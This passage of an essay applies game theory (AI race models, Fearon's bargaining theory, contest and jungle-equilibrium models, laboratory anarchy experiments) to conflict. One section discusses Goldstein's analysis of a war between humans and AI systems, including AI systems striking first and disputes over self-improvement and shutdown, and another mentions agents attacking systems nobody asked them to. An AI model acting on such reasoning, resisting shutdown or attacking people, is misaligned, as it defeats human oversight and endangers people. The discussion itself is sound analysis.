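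Unequal rivals pose a further problem. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race or pause, and assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If the states think catastrophe would be bad enough, both pause. If they are close together in the race and fear losing more than catastrophe, both race. The cases in between include the trust dilemma and a situation in which the leader pauses while the laggard races.

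The two-team example can produce this last case. Let q be 0.25, and suppose the stronger team wins 90 percent of the time when both teams make the same choice, half the time when only the weaker team hurries, and always when only the stronger team hurries. The stronger team does best by being careful, whatever the weaker team does. The weaker team then expects 1 if it is careful and 1.25 if it hurries, so it hurries. Trust can't solve this, because the weaker team already knows that the stronger team is being careful.

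Some experimental evidence supports the worry about laggards. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants based their choices on what their opponent had just done and on who was ahead, and those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. Roussel and colleagues argue that states increasingly fear losing control of AI, and that this fear makes a pause more likely. However, much of their evidence consists of open letters and opinion polls, which only indirectly indicate what a government would do.

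### The proposals of 2026

The choice between these models became a practical question in September 2026. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to slow down enough for safety work to keep up. He worried that AI was speeding up its own development, and he was also concerned about an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators access like an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace, and that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step alone.

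In *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, Cheng (2026) called the move a rare moment of agreement between the major labs, but added that other forces were still pushing for faster development. OpenAI made the same commitment on evaluators.

The race continued. In early November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which called for legislation. He noted that a White House accord had recommended measures similar to his first step across the industry, and that the White House had moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar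 la IA de frontera*, he wants a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Hours after Part 2 was published, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reported. Google had released four frontier models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

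Amodei's evaluators make most sense in an assurance game, where companies would be careful if they could check on each other. In calling for a law, he assumes that at least some companies face something closer to a prisoner's dilemma. He says commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, and that self-regulation isn't enough because a single company that didn't comply could endanger the public. A law can change what such a company gains by hurrying, while an evaluator's report does so only indirectly.

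His policy towards China resembles the case in Armstrong and colleagues' model where enmity is high and capabilities are public, and the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. He wants to keep the controls on chip exports, which would protect that lead. Freedom Bunker also reports him saying that the leading American labs are usually within a few months of each other and seldom more than six months to a year ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, an agreement among the American companies would let them slow down using their lead over China instead of their shorter leads over each other, but that lead is still only months long and would shrink as they slowed.

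Some people who oppose slowing down may think disaster is unlikely, so going fast is worthwhile even if a rival is careful. Others may think China will race whatever America does, so America's best reply is to race too. The second group should welcome a treaty that inspectors could verify, but the first would want to break it. Google's releases don't show which game it thinks it is playing either, because a company that expected others to keep going would do the same in both games.

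The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included everyone. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes people can build it safely. The last two would still apply if everyone could trust everyone else. He therefore differs from Katzke and Futerman, who think the best outcome is that nobody wins the race. What Amodei means by pacing is much closer to the two-team example, in which one team still wins even when both are careful.

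It is too early to tell whether the evaluators will provide the trust that an assurance game needs. thezvi writes that the companies have given evaluators some access but not the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. States that refuse arms inspectors often have a similar reason.

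## Why would rational agents fight when fighting is costly?

Most of the games so far let the players choose only between peace and attack, but real rivals can also make each other offers. Because fighting kills people and destroys property, both sides would do better to agree beforehand on whatever division of land or money a war would lead to. This is a problem for any explanation of war, and Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational leaders ever fail to reach such an agreement.

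### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.6, and the war costs each side 0.1. War is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. Any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than fighting. In general, if A wins with probability p, and war costs A an amount a and B an amount b, both prefer any split that gives A between p − a and p + b. The width of this range is a + b, the total cost of the war, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

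Power still matters in this account. If A's chance of winning rises to 0.8, the range shifts to 0.7–0.9, and A can expect a bigger share without fighting. This supports premises 1 and 2, because relative power is worth having even in peacetime. But it supports only part of premise 4, because arming can improve the terms A gets, while striking first wastes resources that the two sides could have shared.

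The political scientist Kenneth Waltz wrote in 1959 that war occurs because there is nothing to prevent it. Fearon replies that the lack of a world government explains why states are able to fight, but not why they would fight when a deal would do them less harm. He raises the same objection to the security dilemma. If one state's weapons frighten another into attacking, we still need to know why the two didn't negotiate first.

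Fearon's result assumes that the prize is divisible and that neither side enjoys gambling. If A likes risk and values a share x of the prize at only x², it needs a share of about 0.71 to match the 0.5 it expects from war, but B will give up no more than 0.7. Fearon compares such a leader to a compulsive gambler and doubts that there have been many, with Hitler as a possible exception. He also leaves out irrational leaders and leaders who enjoy the benefits of war while their subjects bear the costs, though he thinks leaders who shift the costs this way are very important in practice. For rational agents who bear the costs themselves, he considers three explanations: private information they have reason to misrepresent, goods they cannot divide, and promises they cannot be trusted to keep.

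### Why rivals don't just tell each other the truth

Suppose A thinks it would win with probability 0.8, while B thinks its own chance is 0.6. A will accept no less than 0.7 and B no less than 0.5, so no division satisfies both. Fearon argues that two fully rational agents with the same information would make the same estimate. The disagreement must then come from something only one side knows, such as the quality of its army. Sharing that information could resolve the disagreement, but each side has a reason to lie.

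Suppose A and B agree that A would win a war with probability 0.6, but only B knows whether war would reduce B's payoff by 0.1 or 0.3. A makes one final demand.

| A's demand | If war costs B 0.1 | If war costs B 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | B accepts, A gets 0.7 | B accepts, A gets 0.7 |
| 0.9 | B fights, A gets 0.5 | B accepts, A gets 0.9 |

Suppose A thinks there is a 60 percent chance that B's cost is 0.3 and a 40 percent chance that it is 0.1. Demanding 0.9 brings A 0.74 on average, more than the 0.7 it could get without risking war, so A demands 0.9 and runs a 40 percent risk of war. B could announce that its cost is only 0.1, but it would say this even if its cost were 0.3, because being believed would raise its share from 0.1 to 0.3. Fearon proves that in a game of this kind, such announcements don't change the risk of war as long as A doesn't choose its demand at random. To convince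 A, B has to do something that a weak state would find too dangerous, and that may itself cause a war.

Fearon's main historical example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win and refused to make real concessions over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew more about its own recent military reforms. The Russians had no reason to believe Japan if it told them how good its army was, and revealing its plan of attack might have ruined the plan.

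In the numerical example, neither A nor an outsider who knows no more than A can tell in advance whether A's demand will lead to war. Gartzke (1999) makes a similar but more general argument in *War Is in the Error Term*. He thinks Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

Wars that start this way should tend to end, since fighting shows each side how strong the other is. This counts against premise 5. As Powell (2006) points out in *War as a Commitment Problem*, it also makes private information a poor explanation for long wars. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 lasted at least ten. After a few years, the fighters on both sides usually understand each other well. Sometimes better information even makes war more likely. In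 the late 1930s Britain was unsure how much Hitler wanted, and it became more willing to fight as it grew more confident that it knew his aims.

### Goods that nobody can divide

Some prizes seem impossible to share, such as the Spanish throne. The immediate dispute behind the Franco-Prussian War was over which prince would take it. Fearon accepts that such a prize could cause a war between rational states, but he doubts that many disputes are like this. States can offer concessions on other matters or money, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Rivals can also take turns or draw lots, and Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

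Powell argues that an indivisible prize causes war only because the parties can't make binding promises, so it is a case of the third explanation. In the first example, suppose A and B draw lots for the whole prize, with a 60 percent chance for A. The draw is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, 0.1 more than war for each. It would even suit the compulsive gambler, who gets the gamble without the losses of war. But if B loses the draw, it has nothing, while war is still worth 0.3 to it, so it will fight unless someone can enforce the result. The travellers in the desert had the same problem.

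### Fighting today to avoid a bad peace tomorrow

A promise is hardest to believe when the side making it is about to become stronger. Suppose A and B divide a prize of 1 today and another prize of 1 tomorrow. B would win a war today with probability 0.7, but tomorrow its chance falls to 0.2. Each side loses 0.1 in a war, and the winner of a war today takes both prizes.

If B attacks today, it expects 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3. If B keeps the peace, A can give it at most the whole first prize today, which is worth 1. A war tomorrow would be worth only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 to B, so A will offer 0.1 and B will have to accept. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 to B, so B attacks.

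A would rather avoid this war. It expects only 0.5 from fighting, so it would do better to give B all of today's prize and 0.4 of tomorrow's. But tomorrow A will have no reason to hand over more than 0.1, and both sides know this today. They fight even though neither has misjudged the other or wants war for its own sake. Fearon stresses that the declining state may attack even if it doesn't expect to be attacked, because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger.

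If B's chance of winning fell only to 0.4, A would have to offer it 0.3 tomorrow, which would raise B's payoff from peace to 1.3 and remove its reason to attack. A might therefore want to give up enough of its future strength to keep B's chance at 0.4, since A would then end up with 0.7 instead of the 0.5 it expects from war. Premise 1 leaves out the possibility that an agent may gain by having less power. Fearon finds something similar in classical European diplomacy, where a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make gains too.

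Powell extends the argument to rivals who bargain indefinitely. If both are very patient and war destroys a tenth of everything they could have shared, a sudden rise of about 11 percentage points in one side's chance of winning is enough to cause war. He shows that first-strike advantages, which can make states attack out of fear, work in a similar way. A state that negotiates instead of attacking lets its rival strike first, which shifts power towards that rival.

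The thing in dispute can also be a source of power. In 1939 Stalin demanded some small islands that he apparently considered necessary to defend Leningrad. Finland refused, partly because it expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries went to war. A later result by Fearon, which Powell describes, shows that small concessions need not lead to war if each one changes the balance of power only slightly. The stronger side keeps asking for a little more, and each time the weaker side prefers giving way to fighting. War is a danger when a single concession, such as a mountain pass, abruptly changes the odds of winning.

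The First World War is a common example of preventive war because German leaders feared the growth of Russian power. Fearon thinks this fear made them more willing to risk a war but did not cause one by itself. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

A state can also go to war because its domestic factions can't trust each other's promises. Suppose a government has a 60 percent chance of winning a war that would destroy a tenth of the prize. Whoever holds office keeps 80 percent of what the state has, and the opposition gets the rest. Victory would raise the government's chance of staying in office from 50 to 90 percent. By Powell's formulas, the government would need a peace deal worth about 80 percent of the prize to match what it expects from war, but the foreign rival will offer no more than 64 percent. The opposition would like to promise the government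 a generous share after a change of power, but the government couldn't trust it to keep that promise. Hobbes's argument about individuals has no equivalent, because a single person has no internal opposition that could replace him.

### The price of an armed peace

When a bargain holds, it is because each side could do well enough in a war to make the other prefer the deal, so both usually have to stay armed. If A scraps its army, its chance of winning falls, and B can demand a larger share.

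Powell published a model of this trade-off between weapons and consumption in 1993 and restates it in his later article. Two states have equal incomes that add up to 1 a year, and each spends 0.075 a year on arms to deter the other, which leaves it 0.425 to consume. A war would destroy a fifth of all future income, but the winner would take the rest and no longer need an army. If each side has an even chance of winning, war is worth about 0.4 a year to very patient states, so they stay at peace. If each had to spend 0.125 on deterrence, peace would be worth only 0.375 and they would fight. They would also fight at the original level of spending if either could raise its chance of winning to 55 percent by secretly preparing an attack, since war would then be worth 0.44 to it.

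In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or into some form of dictatorship. Even if deterrence worked perfectly, it could be too expensive to be worth continuing.

In Powell's original model, the states take turns arming and reach a stalemate that can last forever. In Jackson and Morelli's *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars* (2007), the states choose their arms at the same time, and the stalemate generally breaks down. If two states are evenly armed and at peace, one of them can save money by spending slightly less, because a small advantage isn't worth a war to the other. But if the other expects this, it has a reason to arm more heavily and attack. When the cost of war is moderate, each state varies its level of arms unpredictably. Lightly armed "doves" are sometimes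 attacked by heavily armed "hawks", while states in between have enough arms to deter an attack. War is then certain to come eventually, although peace can last a very long time. For instance, if the chance of war is 2 percent each year, peace has about a 36 percent chance of lasting 50 years.

Jackson and Morelli also find that a greater chance of reaching binding settlements makes peace more likely but can leave everyone worse off, because states arm more heavily to get better terms. Counting wars would not measure this harm from anarchy. Hobbes's picture of kings with their guns pointed at each other fits the bargaining theory better than his claim that moderates have to keep conquering their neighbours.

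The theory also helps assess two schools of thought in international relations. Offensive realists, such as John Mearsheimer, think anarchy drives great powers to seek as much power as they can get, while defensive realists, such as Waltz, think states mainly want security and that trying to dominate others usually backfires. Offensive realists are right that more power can benefit even an unthreatened state, because it improves the terms of a deal. This doesn't mean that conquest usually brings more gains than losses, or that a rising state should always take all the power it can. Defensive realists are right that armed states can live at peace, but a state that wants only to keep what it has may still start a war if it expects to become much weaker.

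### Do wars settle anything?

Fearon's model of preventive war depends heavily on the assumption that the winner gets its way permanently. In the example with two prizes, suppose the result of a war today lasts until tomorrow only with probability s. Otherwise the two sides bargain tomorrow as if there had been no war, and B gets 0.1. War today is then worth 0.7 + 0.6s to B. Since peace can be worth 1.1, B has reason to attack only if s is above two thirds.

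A war to escape the cost of deterrence also depends on a lasting victory, because the winner can disband its army only if its rival stays defeated. In both cases, a rational state must believe that war will settle the balance of power for a long time. If it is right, the conflict between those two states ends. If nobody expects a victory to last, as Hobbes thought was true among equals, the conflict may continue, but states have less reason to start any particular war.

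States can be wrong about this, however. Fearon interprets the war over Kuwait in 1991 as an attempt to stop Iraq from gaining control of enough oil to bargain hard with the United States. Iraq lost, but the United States invaded it again 12 years later. The peace that followed Germany's defeat in 1918 lasted about two decades. A war that ends one conflict can also start another with a third party. If A conquers B and takes its resources, C faces a sudden shift in power and has a new reason to attack A.

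### Would AI systems and humans reach a bargain?

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the theory to a possible conflict between humans and AI systems. He considers systems that have goals in conflict with human goals, can reason strategically, and have roughly human-level power. Enough of them could act together as a corporation or as one side in a civil war, so they would not need a government of their own. As with states, a war would destroy things that both sides could use, so there should be some bargain that both prefer to fighting.

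Goldstein thinks humans and AI systems would find it unusually hard to agree on who would win a war. Scores on a multiple-choice test do not translate into a chance of victory, and there are no earlier wars between the two to learn from. He accepts that this difficulty alone would not explain a war, because both sides could be equally uncertain and still agree on the odds. He adds that humans may be overconfident, that both sides may bluff, and that AI systems may draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Only bluffing meets Fearon's strict standard for explaining a war between fully rational agents. Overconfidence and different readings of the evidence may well be more important in practice, but relying on them weakens Goldstein's claim that war could happen even if both sides played their best strategies.

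His argument from shifting power is stronger. He expects AI systems to improve as developers use more data and computing power, sometimes suddenly, and perhaps to speed up their own improvement. Humans would then be in B's position in the example with two prizes. They might attack while they still had a good chance of winning, because they couldn't rely on the AI systems to keep promises made today. The AI systems could foresee this and attack first.

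The two sides would probably also disagree about whether AI systems may improve themselves and whether humans may switch them off. Any agreement on these questions would shift power, as with Stalin's islands. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because even a limited right to it would shift some power. But Fearon's later result suggests that bargaining can handle shifts that are small and gradual. Slowing self-improvement might therefore be worthwhile even without stopping it.

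A war between humans and AI systems might also be harder to contain. Goldstein models this problem as an assurance game in which each side chooses between limited and total war. With his payoffs, holding back is worthwhile if the other side is at least 50 percent likely to do the same. Human armies have sometimes relied on obvious stopping points, such as a coastline or a rule against using nuclear weapons. An AI system may have no cities or civilians that humans could spare in return for it sparing theirs.

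A state has little say in how its rivals develop, but humans build AI systems, so they can influence how fast those systems improve and how well anyone can measure their abilities. Goldstein recommends capping increases in AI systems' capability, monitoring them more carefully and designing them to analyse information as humans do. He also suggests giving them a place in democratic institutions, which would provide some of the enforcement that premise 3 rules out.

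The other difference is that AI systems might not stay at a roughly human level of power. Goldstein excludes far stronger systems from his analysis, because models of strategic conflict don't describe encounters as one-sided as people stepping on anthills. The formula for the bargaining range still gives an answer in such a case. If A would win with probability 0.99 at a cost to itself of only 0.001, it will accept nothing less than 0.989 of the prize. The two sides can still avoid a war, but B would get at most 0.011 of the prize.

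## What equilibrium forms when goods go to the strong?

When one side is far stronger than the other, it can get nearly everything without a war. Most rivals are closer in strength, though, and their strength depends partly on how much they spend. Garfinkel and Skaperdas, in *Economics of Conflict*, say economists have tended to neglect such rivalry because they emphasize the gains from trade. That emphasis leaves out places where property rights are unclear or badly enforced, where conflict typically arises.

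### What a contest costs

The simplest model of such rivalry is a contest, in which each side's chance of winning a prize depends on how much it spends relative to the others. The usual version goes back to the economist Gordon Tullock. Two sides spend x and y on a prize worth V, and neither gets its money back. The first side wins with probability x/(x + y), so it expects

Vx/(x + y) − x

One more unit of spending costs it 1 and improves its chance of winning by y/(x + y)². It should keep spending until the improvement is worth exactly what it costs:

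Vy/(x + y)² = 1

If the sides are equal, x = y and the left-hand side becomes V/(4x), so each spends V/4. For a prize of 100, each side spends 25 and expects to gain 50 − 25 = 25. A coin toss would have given each side 50 on average without any spending, so the 50 they spend between them, half the prize, is wasted.

When n equal rivals compete for a prize worth V, each spends V(n − 1)/n², and together they waste (n − 1)/n of the prize. If the prize is worth 100, ten rivals spend 9 each, or 90 percent of the prize in total, and each has an expected net gain of only 1.

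This contest is very wasteful, but it doesn't escalate. The best reply to a rival who spends y is √(Vy) − y. If the rival raises its spending from 25 to 36, the best reply is 24, because matching the increase would cost more than the better odds are worth. The rival's best reply to 24 is just under 25, so both soon return to about 25. The same happens if the rival cuts its spending to 16. In Richardson's runaway race, by contrast, every increase provokes a larger one. Two rivals who repeat this contest every year will keep spending 25 each indefinitely, a situation much like the armed peace between bargaining states.

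That calculation treats each year's contest as separate. *Fighting against the odds* (Mehlum and Moene, 2005) considers struggles in which the winner gains an edge in later fights, for instance by controlling the army and the police. Suppose winning today's prize of 100 also makes the future worth 60 more to the winner than to the loser. Each side is then competing for 160 and spends 40. Mehlum and Moene find that fighting can intensify as the sides become more unequal, which reverses the usual result, and that unbalanced fights can last a long time. These findings support premise 5 more than the simple contest does, though the higher stakes in this example still lead to a fixed level of spending.

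### When anarchy lasts and when it collapses

In a simple contest, the source of the contestants' resources doesn't matter, but people who fight over land also have to live off it. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Hirshleifer (1995) analyses contestants who divide their efforts between using the resources they hold and fighting to keep or gain more. He describes anarchy as a fragile spontaneous order rather than chaos. It lasts only if fighting isn't too decisive and everyone's income stays above the minimum they need to survive.

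A simplified example shows why decisiveness matters. Suppose A has 60 percent of the land and B has 40 percent, and both use the same fraction of it to support fighters. Next year's ratio of A's land to B's is this year's ratio of A's fighters to B's, raised to the power m, which measures how decisive fighting is. The table shows A's share of the land.

| Year | If m = 0.5 | If m = 2 |
|---|---|---|
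| Start | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 55% | 69% |
| 2 | 53% | 84% |
| 3 | 51% | 96% |

When m is 0.5, extra fighters bring strongly diminishing returns, so A's lead shrinks and the two sides become nearly equal. When m is 2, A's lead helps it gain still more, and it soon has almost everything. Hierarchy then replaces anarchy, and the war ends as Hobbes describes in his discussion of conquest.

The minimum income limits how many rivals can live under anarchy. In the contest for a prize of 100, each of n rivals nets 100/n². If each needs 5 to live, four can survive on 6.25 each, but five would get only 4. Someone then has to die, leave or find another way to live. Hirshleifer says anarchy can also dissolve into what he calls amorphy, in which nobody holds on to resources at all. Fish in the open sea, for example, eat as they move and don't defend territory.

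An earlier article, *The Paradox of Power* (Hirshleifer, 1991), argues that poorer or smaller sides often improve their position relative to richer ones. The rich can support more fighters, but the poor have more reason to fight hard. Suppose the rich side has 150 units of resources and the poor side has 50. Each divides its resources between production and fighting, and they then share everything they have produced in proportion to their fighting effort. In equilibrium, both put 50 into fighting, which is a third of the rich side's resources and all of the poor side's. The rich side produces 100 and loses half of it, so the poor side, which started with a quarter of the resources, ends up with half the income.

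The rich side has no reason to fight harder, since moving another unit from production to fighting would win it a slightly larger share of a smaller total and leave it no better off. But it does fight harder when fighting is decisive enough. For example, if the sides share output in proportion to the fourth power of their fighting effort, the rich side puts about 69 units into fighting and gets 79 percent of the income, slightly more than the 75 percent of resources it started with. Hirshleifer thinks the paradox helps explain why governments redistribute income from rich to poor.

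Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998) tested the theory on pairs of players in a laboratory. Players produced less when the rules made fighting more effective. Under some rules, the gap between their incomes was smaller than the gap between their initial resources, as the paradox predicts.

These models show that the strong do not always get stronger under anarchy. They also suggest that attacking or arming is not always advantageous. Skaperdas (1992), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights*, finds that conflict isn't inevitable even when people interact only once and nothing protects their property.

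Suppose two people can each produce 100 units and will split the total equally if neither arms, so each can expect 100. If one of them moves 10 units from production to weapons, the total falls from 200 to 190. If the weapons raise his share to 52 percent, he gets 98.8, which is less than he would have had unarmed. If they raise it to 55 percent, he gets 104.5, so peace without weapons breaks down. Full cooperation, with nobody arming, can therefore survive if a small amount of weaponry achieves little. It cannot survive in Tullock's contest, because any spending against an unarmed rival wins the whole prize.

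In Skaperdas's model, one person may dominate the other even when they cooperate. The person whose resources contribute less to production tends to gain more power. Someone who is bad at farming gives up less food when he makes a spear than a good farmer would, so he has more reason to make one.

### An economy where the strong simply take

In all of these models, fighting uses up resources. Piccione and Rubinstein (2007), in *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, drop this assumption to see what an economy based purely on force would look like. In their model, everyone knows who is stronger than whom, and a stronger person can take anything a weaker person has. A jungle equilibrium is a division of goods in which nobody wants to take something from a weaker person or pick up something that nobody holds.

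They compare this with a competitive equilibrium, meaning prices and trades at which every person buys what he most wants within his budget and all markets clear. In the market, what a person gets depends on what he owned at the start, while in the jungle it depends on his strength.

Suppose A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C. There are three houses, one by a lake, one on a hill and one beside a noisy road, and each person can use only one.

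| Person | Order of preference | House in the jungle | House owned before trading | House after trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lake, hill, road | Lake | Road | Road |
| B | Hill, lake, road | Hill | Lake | Hill |
| C | Lake, hill, road | Road | Hill | Lake |

To find the jungle equilibrium, we let the strongest person choose first. A takes the lake house and B takes the hill house, which leaves C with the house beside the road. A and B already have their favourites, and C would prefer either of their houses but can't take one from anyone stronger.

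In the market, B and C swap houses because each prefers the other's. The swap is a competitive equilibrium if, for example, the lake and hill houses cost 2 each and the road house costs 1. A wants the lake house but can't afford it, and he isn't allowed to take it by force.

Both outcomes are efficient, which means nobody could be better off without somebody else being worse off. Moving C out of the road house, for instance, would give A or B a house he likes less. The market outcome would also be the jungle outcome if C were the strongest and A the weakest. Piccione and Rubinstein show that when people divide houses this way, every efficient outcome is a jungle equilibrium for some ranking of strength.

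They prove more generally that a jungle equilibrium always exists, even when goods are divisible, like grain and cloth. If preferences and limits on consumption meet standard mathematical conditions, there is only one equilibrium and it is efficient. The proof starts with the strongest person, who has the one bundle he likes best. The second strongest has the bundle he likes best from what remains, and so on down to the weakest.

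Economists often praise markets for being efficient. Rubinstein says his purpose was partly to show how little this praise establishes. In lectures, he asks his audience to imagine a first economics class at the "University of the Jungle". An efficient division can be very unfair, whether it comes from inherited wealth or from force. In another of the paper's examples, gold has the same effect as strength in the jungle. A chief owns all the houses and wants only gold, while several merchants have different amounts of gold and want only houses. The merchant with the most gold gets the house he likes best, the next richest gets his favorite of the rest, and the poorest gets whatever is left.

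The result depends on limits to how much each person can use. With no limit on his use, the strongest person would take everything in equilibrium. Piccione and Rubinstein think such limits are realistic for basic needs, but accept that people may want unlimited wealth for influence, display or status. This seriously weakens the model as an answer to Hobbes, whose people have a restless desire for power and often care about being admired.

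The jungle can also be inefficient when people produce goods. Suppose A can grow all the food he can eat on either good land or poor land. He has no reason to leave the good land for B, even though B could use it to produce more.

### Why nobody fights in the jungle

The jungle satisfies premise 3, since no authority protects anyone's property and what people get depends entirely on relative power. Yet nobody fights, because C knows that he would lose to A and would gain nothing by resisting. A gives up nothing by taking the lake house. Rubinstein points out that when both sides know who is stronger, the stronger one can persuade the weaker one to hand over his goods without a struggle. He adds that societies often create rituals that help people recognize relative power and so avoid conflict.

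Power can come from rank, seniority or charm as well as physical strength, as Richter and Rubinstein (2024) note in *Equilibrium in the Jungle*. In an office car park where senior staff get the best spaces, a new employee who knows the custom doesn't try to park in the director's space.

So premise 4 is false in this world, because striking first would not help the weak. But Piccione and Rubinstein avoid the problem of arming by assuming each person's strength is fixed. If people could buy strength, A would have to keep spending to stay ahead. Suppose moving from the road house to the lake house is worth 10 to both A and C, and each one's chance of getting the lake house is his share of their combined spending on weapons. By the formula for two rivals, each spends 2.5, so together they spend half of the gain on weapons.

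Uncertainty about strength can also cause fights. Suppose challenging A would cost C 2. If C knows he will lose, he stays at home. But if he thinks he has a 30 percent chance of winning the lake house, he expects to gain 3 at a cost of 2, so he attacks. He may attack even if A is in fact certain to win.

If seizing goods involves losses even for the winner, but people know who would win, there may be less violence but also less efficiency. Suppose A starts in the hill house and B in the lake house. A prefers the lake house, but only by 2, and he would lose 3 by seizing it. He stays where he is, even though B would also prefer to swap. Both could gain from a voluntary swap if they trusted each other enough.

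*From Jungle to Civilized Economy* uses a similar idea to explain how trade might begin. In its model, people bargain in a jungle where outcomes are partly random, and they arrive at a division that follows a Talmudic rule for dividing a bankrupt estate. This division is inefficient, so people can gain by trading. The paper concludes that a market economy could develop from Hobbes's state of nature without a social contract or a regulator. The model shows that this is possible in theory, but it would take historical evidence to show that any economy began this way.

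Coalitions are a greater threat to the peace of the jungle, and Piccione and Rubinstein mostly leave them for later research. Hobbes thought even the strongest person was in danger from weaker people who joined forces. Suppose A, B and C have to divide 100 sacks of grain, and any two of them can overpower the third without loss. If A and B take 50 each, C can offer A 60 and keep 40 for himself. B can then offer C 50, and so on. No division is safe, because there are always two people who together hold no more than two thirds of the grain, and they can take the rest.

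This model comes closer to endless conflict than any other in this section, and it doesn't require uncertainty. But it assumes that people will join any coalition that offers them a little more today. If A expects B and C to turn on him tomorrow, he may prefer to stay with B for 50 sacks. Small losses from fighting would also discourage people from changing sides for a small gain. Peace would then depend on whether allies expect each other to stay loyal, and under premise 3, no authority will enforce that loyalty.

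### Anarchy in the laboratory

Economists have set up small anarchies in the laboratory to test whether people behave as these models predict. In *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)*, Duffy and Kim (2003) put students into groups of ten for 30 rounds. In each round, a student could be a producer or a predator, though the instructions gave these roles neutral names. Producers divided their time between making goods and defending them, while predators spent all their time taking goods.

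The producers together kept a fraction D/(D + 3.4P) of what they made, where D is the ratio of time spent on defence to time spent on production, and P is the ratio of predators to producers. This is another contest, and the odds strongly favour predators. If everyone had produced and spent no time on defence, each student would have earned $6 a round. A single predator among such undefended producers would have earned $54.

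In equilibrium, seven of the ten students are predators, and the other three are producers who spend 70 percent of their time on defence. Predators earn $0.60 a round and producers earn $0.41. In a second version of the experiment, an eleventh student chose how much time all the producers had to spend on defence, and earned whatever a producer earned. This student's best choice is 80 percent, which makes producing more profitable than predation. The other ten should then all become producers and earn $1.20 each.

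Duffy and Kim ran each version three times. The table shows the averages for the last ten rounds.

| Version | Predators, predicted | Predators, observed | Time on defence, predicted | Time on defence, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No government | 7 of 10 | 7.47 of 10 | 70% | 56% |
| One student sets defence | 0 of 10 | 0.57 of 10 | 80% | 79% |

The groups without a government came fairly close to the prediction, but one was much less stable than the others. Its producers spent only 29 percent of their time on defence in the last ten rounds, and in two of its 30 rounds everyone became a predator, so nobody produced anything. This is the amorphy that Hirshleifer describes, although it never lasted. Most students switched between the two roles instead of settling into one.

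The eleventh student played a much more limited role than Hobbes's sovereign. He didn't punish anyone or forbid predation, and only made sure that all producers defended themselves well enough. All three students who had this role later tried lowering the required level of defense to 70 percent, hoping that the others would keep producing and everyone would earn more. Each time, between four and eight students turned to predation. Because the eleventh student's interests were the same as the producers', the experiment doesn't show what would happen under a ruler who could gain by robbing his subjects. We also can't learn much about human nature from the high number of predators, because Duffy and Kim deliberately chose payoffs that made predation attractive.

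In *Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict*, Smith, Skarbek and Wilson (2009) gave people more freedom. Six students at a time won units according to their quiz scores, then had 40 minutes to earn money from them. Each unit earned money unless a student used it for attack or defence. An attacker with o units of offence succeeded against d units of defence with probability o/(o + d), as in Tullock's contest. In half of the 12 sessions, students could also form groups with shared defences, combined attacks and a private chat room.

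Smith and colleagues tested the philosopher Robert Nozick's idea that people under anarchy would form associations for mutual protection, and that one would eventually dominate each area and bring order. They measured efficiency by the average share of units that were earning money, which was 27.7 percent in sessions with groups and 35.1 percent in those without. The difference was not statistically significant, but it doesn't suggest that groups helped. In one session, all six students joined the same group but continued to rob each other.

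Outcomes varied widely around the averages, even under the same rules. Of the six sessions without groups, two reached efficiencies of 88 and 61 percent, while the other four were between 12 and 22 percent. In the best session, one student proposed a truce early, and the students later returned units they had stolen. In another, most students wanted a truce, but one hardly spoke and never agreed, and the fighting continued. This looks more like an assurance game than a prisoner's dilemma, since peace usually held once everyone agreed to it, but one person's refusal could prevent it.

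Talking was not enough to bring peace. In 2008, Benjamin Powell and Bart Wilson published a similar experiment with eight sessions in which students couldn't communicate. The efficiencies of those sessions all fell between the best and worst of Smith and colleagues' six sessions without groups, and Smith and colleagues found no evidence that their chat room had made people more cooperative on average. But with so few sessions, they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

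These students were playing for real money. A student with an average number of units could have made about $44 if everyone had kept the peace throughout, but because of war, students made $14.50 on average. However, they knew that the experiment would end within 90 minutes and that nobody could hurt them, so they had little time to build a reputation and much less reason for fear than the people Hobbes describes.

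### Societies of language models

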